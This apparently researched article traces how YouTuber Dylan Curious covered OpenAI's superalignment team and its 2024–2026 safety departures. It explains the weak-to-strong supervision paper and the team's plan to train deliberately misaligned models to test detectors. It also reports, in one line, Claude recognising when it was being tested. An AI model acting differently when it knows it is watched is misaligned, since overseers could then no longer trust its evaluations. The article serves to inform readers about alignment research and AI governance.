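# Dylan Curious on the 2024 OpenAI safety departures and the end of the superalignment team

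## Dylan Curious and OpenAI before May 2024

Dylan Curious is the on-screen name of Dylan Jorgensen, who presents news about artificial intelligence on YouTube, in a newsletter and on two podcasts. In March 2024 he wrote about a change in the leadership of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two months later Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned. The background to his March comments includes their team's work and the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

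Jorgensen presents himself as an explainer. In his biography on *Dylan Jorgensen*, a speaker page for the consumer technology trade show CES, he calls himself "an AI enthusiast and self-proclaimed professional futurist" and promises to be a friendly guide who clears away jargon. CES also listed him on an 8 January 2025 panel, *Integrating AI to Create Better Content*, about AI tools for video editing and graphics.

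His YouTube channel and newsletter were both running by March 2024, and his podcasts seem to have come later, so anything he published about OpenAI that spring most likely went out on YouTube or in the newsletter. On his own show, *Dylan Curious*, he describes himself as "just a guy trying to understand AI one podcast at a time". The earliest episode in a partial list, My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Dylan Curious*, dates from 7 April 2025, and the show was still releasing episodes in 2026. He also hosts interviews with Wes Roth, another AI YouTuber, on *AI Pod by Wes Roth and Dylan Curious*, which Apple's podcast directory lists as active in 2025 and 2026. He wrote up several of those interviews in the newsletter between 22 June and 1 July 2025, under the heading *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast*.

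### The superalignment team

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For chatbots, the standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers from the chatbot, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. This method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They can usually do that for a summary or a recipe, but they could not do it for a million lines of extremely complicated code, an example from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023).

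OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Fortune (2024) described it as "a single AI system as smart as any person". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and is further off. On 5 July 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever announced a team that would work on aligning superintelligence. Sutskever was a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Leike was its head of alignment. They said in a footnote that they had focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the more difficult case.

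In the announcement, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no method for steering it. They set themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They said success would include evidence and arguments good enough to convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

The team planned to automate most of this work. It would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. OpenAI would then run it on a very large amount of computing power and use it to align more capable systems step by step. The host of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from later that month, described the first stage as building a "trustworthy" researcher. Trustworthiness matters a great deal because an automated researcher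 with hidden faults may pass them on to everything it helps to align.

Most of the plan therefore concerned how to train and check that first system. During training, other AI systems would help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study how models generalise from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they can't. To check the system, the team would use automated tools to search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. The researchers would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them.

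OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. The promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company grew. It was still a large and unusually specific commitment, but Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power.

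### A weak model as teacher

The team's first paper, by Burns and colleagues including Leike and Sutskever, came out in December 2023 and directly addressed the supervision problem. The researchers had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence.

The experiment begins with the small model. The researchers fine-tune it on correct answers, measure its accuracy, and have it label a fresh set of examples. Some of its labels are wrong. They then fine-tune the large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measure how well it does against the true answers. Finally they fine-tune the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling for what it could have achieved with a perfect teacher. From these three scores they calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

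PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling score − weak score)

If the small model gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 90%, a large model that reaches 75% after learning from the small one has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

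It isn't obvious that the PGR should ever rise above zero, because the training rewards the large model for reproducing the labels, and with unlimited data a perfect fit would reproduce every mistake as well. The researchers hoped that a large model had already learned the relevant abilities from the text it was first trained on. Even a poor teacher would then be good enough, since it would only have to indicate which task to do.

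The researchers tried this with models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in the computing power used to train them. In almost every setting the student beat its teacher, but by how much depended heavily on the task:

- On 22 standard language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was tiny by comparison. The largest students often recovered more than half.
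- On chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best first move, the smallest teachers gave a PGR near zero. When teacher and student were close in size it could exceed 40%, but for any given teacher it fell as the student grew.
- On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the models that predict which answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

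The third result matters most for the team's purpose because predicting human preferences is a central step in aligning chatbots. It was also the weakest of the three. Burns and colleagues concluded that existing human feedback methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also tested remedies, including an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where these contradict the teacher. On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the resulting model typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although its teacher was only at the level of GPT-2. However, the extra term could make results worse when the two models were close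 in size.

Another remedy was to go in steps, using the small model to train a slightly larger one, which was then used to train a still larger one. OpenAI hoped to reach superintelligence in a similar way, with each generation of models helping to align the next. The method clearly helped with chess, but the gains were small on the language tasks and there were none on the preference data.

Burns and colleagues named two reasons why the real problem could be harder than their version. First, a future model will probably have a very good internal representation of how people think, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. Second, GPT-4 had already been trained on a vast amount of text by people who could do these tasks well, so it already had the skill to be drawn out. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human range. The researchers offered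 their methods as a proof of concept and did not recommend using them in products. OpenAI published the code alongside the paper and set aside $10 million in grants for outside work on the alignment of superhuman AI.

Work of this kind has since become much more automated. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model raised the PGR on a chat task to 0.97, while two human researchers tuning earlier methods had reached 0.23. However, one of the methods the Claude copies developed brought no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

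### Altman's firing and return

A month before the paper came out, Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, had helped to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The company's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and stated that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Most of the staff threatened to leave. On 20 November Sutskever wrote on X that he regretted his part in the decision, and by the end of the month Altman was back in charge. A new initial board took over, with Bret Taylor as chair alongside Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and Microsoft gained a non-voting seat, as Laird reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* (2023). Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had all taken part in the firing, gave up their seats, according to Gizmodo. Sutskever stayed with the company, and in a message to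 staff that OpenAI published, Altman called him "a guiding light of the field" and wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards him.

Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, when OpenAI announced his return along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. The law firm WilmerHale had just finished reviewing Altman's firing. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but kept the full report private.

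### His comments in March 2024

Dylan Curious covered this news in a newsletter issue titled *Will AI News Save My YouTube Channel?* The issue is undated, but the board change happened in early March, according to press reports such as The Milsource's *Sam Altman joins three new directors on OpenAI's board* (10 March 2024). Covering AI news was new for him. He describes it as an experiment with a different format for his channel and credits other YouTubers with the idea.

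He names one of those YouTubers as "Matt Provid", which looks like a mishearing of the channel name MattVidPro, and he calls Simo "Fiji". Speech-recognition software makes mistakes like these, so the text may well be a summary of a video, perhaps written by a machine. It went out under his name, so it is fair to hold him to its content, but it would be unwise to read much into a particular adjective.

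He opens his account of OpenAI with "the reinstatement of CEO Sam Altman". This is imprecise, because Altman had been back as chief executive for more than three months and had now regained only his board seat. He says the details of the breach of trust between Altman and the board members remain confidential, and that the episode "underscores the intricate dynamics of trust and governance" at leading technology companies. He doesn't speculate about the breach or take the side of either Altman or the directors who fired him.

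He is plainly positive about the new directors. He reads their appointment as OpenAI's response to the crisis and as a sign of a "broader, multidisciplinary approach", and describes them by field: biotechnology for Desmond-Hellmann, entertainment law for Seligman, commerce for Simo. OpenAI had described the appointments as a first step in enlarging the board, and had stressed the three directors' experience of running global organisations and dealing with regulators. His reading is compatible with that but leaves a good deal out. A wider range of professions on the board doesn't settle whether it can overrule its chief executive, the question that arose in November. Going by the careers OpenAI listed, none of the three came from AI safety research.

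Sutskever, Leike and the superalignment team do not appear in the issue. Dylan Curious comes closest to their subject in a general passage near the end, where he asks readers to stay "both critical and open-minded" and mentions ethical considerations, unequal access and the responsibility of steering AI towards good outcomes.

A later issue, *AI For Thirsty Humans*, has much the same tone. It is also undated, but he discusses Meta's Llama 3, which came out in April 2024, so he probably wrote it within a few weeks of the resignations. He reports that Anthropic's Claude had surprised researchers by recognising when they were testing it, calls this "a fascinating, if somewhat unnerving, advancement", and moves on to a museum's talking lobster telephone. Other items cover a beauty pageant for AI-generated characters and a robot that ties shoelaces. Nothing in the issue is about OpenAI.

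## The May 2024 resignations and his response

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned on 14 May 2024, the day after the company launched a new flagship model. OpenAI had closed the team by the end of that week. Leike publicly blamed the company's priorities, while Sutskever praised its leaders as he left. Dylan Curious wrote about the new model around that time, but no comment from him about the resignations has been found for May or early June 2024.

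### From the launch to the closure of the team

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on Monday 13 May. It could work with text, audio and video in real time, and people compared its voice to that of the AI companion in the film *Her* (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*).

On Tuesday OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him as chief scientist. Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Pachocki had worked there since 2017 and was its research director. Within hours Leike posted "I resigned" on X and gave no reason. According to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a chronology updated during the week, the team at first seemed set to continue under John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder.

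Leike explained his resignation in a long thread on Friday 17 May. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and would fold it into its wider research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

Few outsiders seem to have expected it to succeed. That week, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave OpenAI a 3% chance of announcing by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, down only two points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, collected the forecast and many other reactions to the news in *OpenAI: Exodus*.

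### The two farewells

Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's progress had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, the executive Mira Murati, and Pachocki. He said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him and that he would give details later. Hetzner took the message as a hint that Sutskever was not leaving over safety concerns.

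In his own thread, Leike wrote warmly about his colleagues but harshly criticized the company. He said he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, but he had disagreed with its leaders over its core priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a breaking point". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that over the past years, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...".

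Leike's complaint went beyond his own budget. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring, confidentiality and the effects on society alongside alignment. He kept his criticism general, and didn't name Altman, mention the promised computing power, or point to a particular model that OpenAI had released too early. At the end he asked the remaining staff to change the company's culture and told them he was counting on them, so he presumably thought it could still change.

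Of the two statements, the critical one is better evidence. OpenAI had been getting departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, so they could praise it freely but could lose money by criticising it. Lukas Gloor, one of the commenters Mowshowitz quoted, thought that Sutskever had either given in to pressure or was genuinely not very worried about OpenAI's direction and mainly wanted to pursue his new project. Sutskever's message is consistent with either explanation.

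### Neglect of safety

No single explanation fits both men equally well. For Leike, the most direct explanation is the one he gave, that OpenAI was neglecting safety. He had run the safety work he said was neglected, and his colleagues took him seriously. According to Hetzner, OpenAI researcher Carroll Wainwright wrote that no one had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe and beneficial.

Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. This supports Leike's account but goes further than he did, since he wrote only that his team was "sometimes" short of it. Mowshowitz also went beyond what Leike wrote when he summarised his thread as saying that OpenAI had failed to honour its commitment.

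Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends partly on the schedule. The announcement didn't say how much compute the team would get in each of the four years. At an even pace, a little over a fifth of the total would have been due by the time the team closed. A slow start would have been compatible with the wording, and might have been sensible for a new group still working out what to run. But Leike described a team that couldn't get enough compute for research already under way. Closing the team also left the rest of the pledge without an obvious recipient.

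Other departures point in the same direction, though less clearly than the raw count suggests. Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within six months, at a time when the superalignment team had about 20 members:

- Sutskever and Leike.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired in April for allegedly leaking confidential information. Mowshowitz thought the breach sounded technical and harmless.
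- William Saunders, who resigned in February and declined to say why.
- Ryan Lowe, who mentioned only that he had other projects.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

Only two of the seven, Leike and Kokotajlo, had publicly given OpenAI's approach to safety as their reason for leaving. Some of the others may have privately agreed with them, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

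If OpenAI did put products first, competition and money are the likely causes. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described the company and its rivals as racing to build the most capable and autonomous systems possible. Altman had said earlier that month that he was prepared to burn billions of dollars a year in pursuit of AGI, but he still had to secure the funding. Hetzner thought this meant constantly delivering results ahead of rivals such as Google.

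In a short first reply to Leike, Altman wrote "He's right we have a lot more to do" and promised that the company would do it, according to ABC 17 News' *Shocking*. He accepted the criticism in general terms without saying what would change.

He and Brockman then published a longer reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that they did not yet know when their more capable models would reach the company's "safety bar for releases", and that it was fine if this delayed a launch. This addresses the charge that OpenAI was rushing out products. But Leike also complained about research for models that did not exist yet, and a company can delay every risky launch and still give that research too few chips. To Mowshowitz, the longer reply seemed to contain nothing new.

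Altman was more candid in a later interview with the New Yorker. Asked about the loss of safety researchers, he said his "vibes" didn't really fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark suggests that he and people like Leike differed in outlook, but it doesn't settle how much computing power the team should have had or how much it got.

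### The aftermath of Altman's firing

A simpler possible explanation for Sutskever's exit is that he had helped fire his boss, Altman, who then returned. Entrepreneur cited a New York Times report that nobody had seen Sutskever in the office since November. His successor, Pachocki, was one of three senior researchers who resigned the day after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned once Altman did.

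Goldman also connected the exits with the firing in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024). The wound in the title is the crisis of six months earlier, which was supposed to have been resolved.

This explanation works less well for Leike, who had no seat on the board and gave a different reason for leaving. He wrote in his thread that safety had been losing out to products over the past "years", so he thought the problem was older than the November crisis. But he placed his team's struggles in the past few "months", after the crisis. Sutskever was the most senior person on the team, so if he was absent from November onwards, the team may have lost its best advocate when OpenAI's executives divided up the computing power. This is conjecture, though it fits the timing.

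Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, linked both the crisis and the departures to Altman. Her sources said that safety-minded employees had gradually lost faith in him, and one described trust collapsing "like dominoes falling one by one". A source said that by the end, staff no longer believed the company meant what it said about its values. On this account, the failed firing was one stage in a longer breakdown of trust, and Leike could have lost trust in Altman without having had any part in the firing. The account relies on anonymous sources, however, and Leike himself wrote about "leadership" and priorities and never said that he distrusted anyone.

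The November crisis also can't explain why safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI for years, though it may well have determined when Sutskever left. Some had already left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, and The Decoder traced their departure to much the same concerns. Jeffrey Ladish, another commenter in Mowshowitz's post, counted Sutskever and Leike as the second generation of safety leaders the company had lost.

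### Spreading safety work across the company

OpenAI described the end of the team as a reorganisation. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research to help meet its safety goals, according to NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024).

There is a reasonable case for organising the work this way. Safety researchers who sit with the people building the models are more likely to change what those people do than a separate team, whose papers can be good and still be ignored. Several items on Leike's list, such as security and monitoring, also need more than one team.

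The superalignment team was studying how to control systems that OpenAI had not yet built. A group with a product to launch has an obvious reason to fix a chatbot that might give dangerous answers next month, but much less reason to spend time and chips on supervising a superintelligence that may be years away. Mowshowitz made a similar distinction, describing most of OpenAI's other safety work as everyday efforts with an easy business case. The reorganisation could therefore have strengthened the safety work that products needed while the long-term research declined.

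It is also a poor explanation for the resignations. News of the reorganisation came out only after both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had apparently chosen Schulman to replace them. More likely the company was deciding what to do with a team whose leaders had left.

If the purpose was to keep the team's expertise and spread it to other projects, the next three months went badly, because more safety researchers left the company. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more who had left OpenAI's work on AGI safety, including Schulman and Collin Burns, the first author of the team's paper on weak models as teachers. Izmailov, the second author, was one of the two men OpenAI had fired in April. Kokotajlo said that the resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety researchers. The list doesn't give each person's reasons, so it doesn't prove that the new arrangement drove them out.

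### His newsletter on GPT-4o

Dylan Curious opens his undated newsletter issue *ChatGPT-4o, Google I/O, IBM AI, Disney Imagineering AI & More* with enthusiasm for OpenAI's new model. He writes that it is "taking conversational AI to new heights" and says it can understand emotions and adapt its replies to the user's mood. He asks readers to imagine an assistant that could offer "personalized support and encouragement" when they need it most. He raises no concerns about how OpenAI had tested the model or how the company was run.

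He then moves quickly through the rest of the week's news, including a swarm of small robots inspired by snails, IBM's Granite models for writing code, and a robot hand that is very hard to break. He compares the prospect of AI agents that flirt on their owners' behalf to the television series *Black Mirror*. He ends with his most reflective passage, on "planetary sapience", the idea that all the biological and artificial intelligence on Earth forms a single evolving entity. He asks readers to consider the broader implications of AI as it spreads, but doesn't connect this with the people who build it.

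Dylan Curious said very little in the issue about what he thought of the resignations, partly because of when he probably wrote it. The issue covers GPT-4o and Google's I/O conference, which ExoBrain (2024), another AI newsletter, also discussed in its issue of 17 May. The conference opened on 14 May, so he can't have finished the issue before the day of the resignations, but he could easily have finished it before Leike published his reasons that Friday.

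The text may also be incomplete. Its title mentions Disney's Imagineering division, but the text has no item about it. If the issue summarizes a longer video, as the March issue seems to have done, it may have left out other things too.

Dylan Curious's praise for GPT-4o doesn't show that he sided with OpenAI against Leike. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, also said that he had really enjoyed the company's products, but he was sad to see so many people leave and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the decade at about 25%. Dylan Curious's comments in March don't show where he stood in the dispute either, since he wrote them two months before Leike complained.

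## Whistleblower letters and later exits, June 2024 to 2026

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation, the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose their equity under their exit contracts if they criticised the company. OpenAI withdrew most of those terms within a week. That summer whistleblowers wrote two letters asking for further changes. Safety staff continued to leave, and OpenAI fired three of them in October 2026. Dylan Curious wrote about criticism of OpenAI in June 2024, but the subject was surveillance.

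### The exit contracts

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests in stages. Employees usually think of vested equity as money they have already earned, but those leaving OpenAI could lose it unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The exit papers also included a non-disparagement agreement.

The software developer Simon Willison quoted the main points of the Vox report on his blog. According to Willison (2024), the agreement barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or broke it after signing, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

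Some people had only seven days to sign. When one former employee refused and looked for a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers, in which a private company arranges for its staff to sell some of their shares. Without these sales, he might have had no way to turn his equity into money for years.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it but should have. Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity terms, signed by Altman and other executives. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* presented the signatures as a sign that he did know. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but it weakens his excuse. It also matters little that OpenAI had never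 carried out the threat to take back equity, since the threat alone could keep people quiet.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It was also releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements and removing the language from its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release excluded "mutual" agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people probably negotiate such terms most often, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most about the company. It is not known whether Sutskever had a mutual agreement.

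Former staff still had a duty of confidentiality after the change. Most could now call OpenAI reckless without risking their equity, but they couldn't publish the internal test results or plans that might have proved it.

### The Right to Warn letter

Twelve days later, on 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

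Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, signed the letter by name, as did Carroll Wainwright, who had praised Leike's safety work in May. Leike and Sutskever are not among the named signatories. Three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and dangers that outsiders can't find out. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments, none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. This left their own staff among the few people who could hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

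They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff speak publicly about the risks of its technology, provided they protect trade secrets.
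4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the problem have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle in May. The fourth is the most demanding for a company, which would have to agree in advance not to punish certain leaks. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should try it before going public. But they didn't say who would decide whether the process had failed, and an employee and an employer could easily disagree.

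Casey Newton objected in his technology newsletter, Platformer, that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. His article, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, came out on the day of the letter. The complaint is reasonable, since readers can't do much with a warning that describes no particular incident. The signatories had explained in the letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising their concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

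That explains why they published no documents or figures. It is a less convincing reason for giving no examples at all, because Leike had said in May, without disclosing any numbers, that his team was short of computing power.

A more specific accusation appeared in July, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet the company's self-imposed May launch date. Dylan Curious had praised the model in May. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote in a letter to Altman that several employees had described OpenAI as having "squeezed" its safety protocols, and that the episode had led some current and former staff to speak out. This accusation is much closer to what Newton wanted, and it supports Leike's complaint that products were taking priority over safety.

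### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, he represented "one or more" anonymous people and referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed.

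US law forbids companies, including private ones, to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. Kohn alleged that OpenAI's contracts had done this in at least four ways, which Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) listed:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
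- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities rules.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowing.

Kohn asked the SEC to make companies tell current and former staff that such terms were void. He also wanted significant fines, even for companies that had since corrected their contracts, so OpenAI's changes in May would not have exempted it.

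His approach avoided a problem that the Right to Warn signatories had pointed out, which is that a company may break no law by training a dangerous model. Its employment contracts can be illegal whatever the model does. However, the protection he sought was narrower, because it would have helped someone take evidence to a federal regulator but not warn the public.

Grassley took up the complaint on 1 August. He gave OpenAI two weeks to say whether it had removed the restrictive terms, and asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023.

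### His newsletter on Edward Snowden

Dylan Curious began *Edward Snowden, SpaceX, ChatGPT, Joe Rogan, Mamba-2, Tooncraft & More* with an item headed "Open AI Drama and Security Concerns". The item is about Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), although the heading would suit the resignations or the whistleblowers' letter.

In a three-sentence item, Dylan Curious writes that Snowden criticised OpenAI over the possible misuse of AI for surveillance, and that this started a debate about how to balance progress in AI with privacy. He calls it a complex issue and a reminder to "stay vigilant about the ethical implications of AI development". He doesn't say whether he thinks Snowden was right.

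He also leaves out that Snowden was reacting to OpenAI's recent appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board. Snowden called this "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth", according to Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*. Dylan Curious's summary is much milder, and without the appointment his readers couldn't tell why Snowden was complaining then. In March, by contrast, Dylan Curious had named OpenAI's three new directors and welcomed their experience.

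The issue is undated, but Roytburg's article appeared on 14 June, so Dylan Curious probably wrote the issue in mid-June or later. By then the Right to Warn letter had been public for more than a week. He mentions neither the letter nor OpenAI's safety staff, and moves on to a robot gripper inspired by geckos. Near the end he warns readers to be careful about what they download, because of malicious AI tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. As with the GPT-4o issue, the text may be incomplete, because the title names ChatGPT and Joe Rogan but the text has no item on either.

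No comment from Dylan Curious on the exit contracts, either letter or the later departures has turned up in his newsletter or his podcast episodes from 2025 and 2026. A May 2025 episode is titled *OpenAI - The Story They Tried to Bury*, but its description doesn't mention the exits, so it's unclear whether he discussed them.

### Departures in 2024 and early 2025

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024. In June, Sutskever announced his new company, Safe Superintelligence. The name suggests that he still cared about safety, despite his friendly farewell to OpenAI. In September, Fortune (2024) reported that he had raised alarms about Altman paying too little attention to the risks of AI, and had played an important part in the board's decision to fire Altman. This makes it more likely that Sutskever had concerns about safety when he left, although it doesn't show that they were his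 main reason for leaving.

In August Kokotajlo told Fortune that, by his estimate, the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised protest.

Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was estimating from outside, and the total depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. But his estimate seems plausible, because the departures that Mowshowitz and Fortune had listed by then add up to 15, close to the 14 that his figures imply.

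Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior researchers announced on 25 September that they were leaving. On the same day Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. That is much broader than the superalignment team's work of finding technical ways to control superintelligence, so the new team was not a replacement for it.

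Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left in October, and the company closed its AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that he had faced problems over research he wanted to publish, and recalled that Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. More computing power, which Leike had wanted, would not have solved Brundage's problem, because publishing policy research takes very little. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that, with him and the team gone, she thought she could work towards safe AGI more effectively outside the company.

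Steven Adler, another former safety researcher, announced his exit in January 2025 and wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". Fortune (2025) quoted his argument that even a company that wanted to be careful would face rivals who cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. If he was right, new leaders or a larger safety budget at OpenAI would have had only a limited effect. He hoped that AI companies would speak openly about the regulation needed to stop the race.

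### Reorganisations and dismissals in 2026

The mission alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI had disbanded it by 12 February 2026, when Panda (2026) reported the news in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*. The company moved the team's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

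Altman's remark that his "vibes" did not fit traditional AI safety came from a New Yorker profile that April. He also said there that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but that things in AI change extremely quickly. The Decoder gave the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Altman said in 2019 that it was too dangerous to release in full, and a few years later he made far more capable models free to everyone.

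It is reasonable for Altman to change his mind as evidence comes in, but safety researchers plan their work around a company's promises, and the superalignment team had planned for four years. Altman was also blunt with employees who raised concerns about OpenAI's Pentagon contracts, telling them that they might approve of one military operation and object to another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." He was talking about military decisions rather than alignment, so the remark is only indirect evidence of how he dealt with safety researchers.

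More safety leaders left that summer. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving in July as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left the same month. By mid-August, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

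The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

These departures were part of a wider change of leadership before OpenAI's expected stock market listing. Its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left at about the same time, and one person told Axios that the company was finally clearing out underperforming leaders. So not all of the exits are evidence of a dispute about safety. But OpenAI merged safety with research for much the same reasons that it closed the superalignment team in 2024, and the merger posed the same risk to long-term research.

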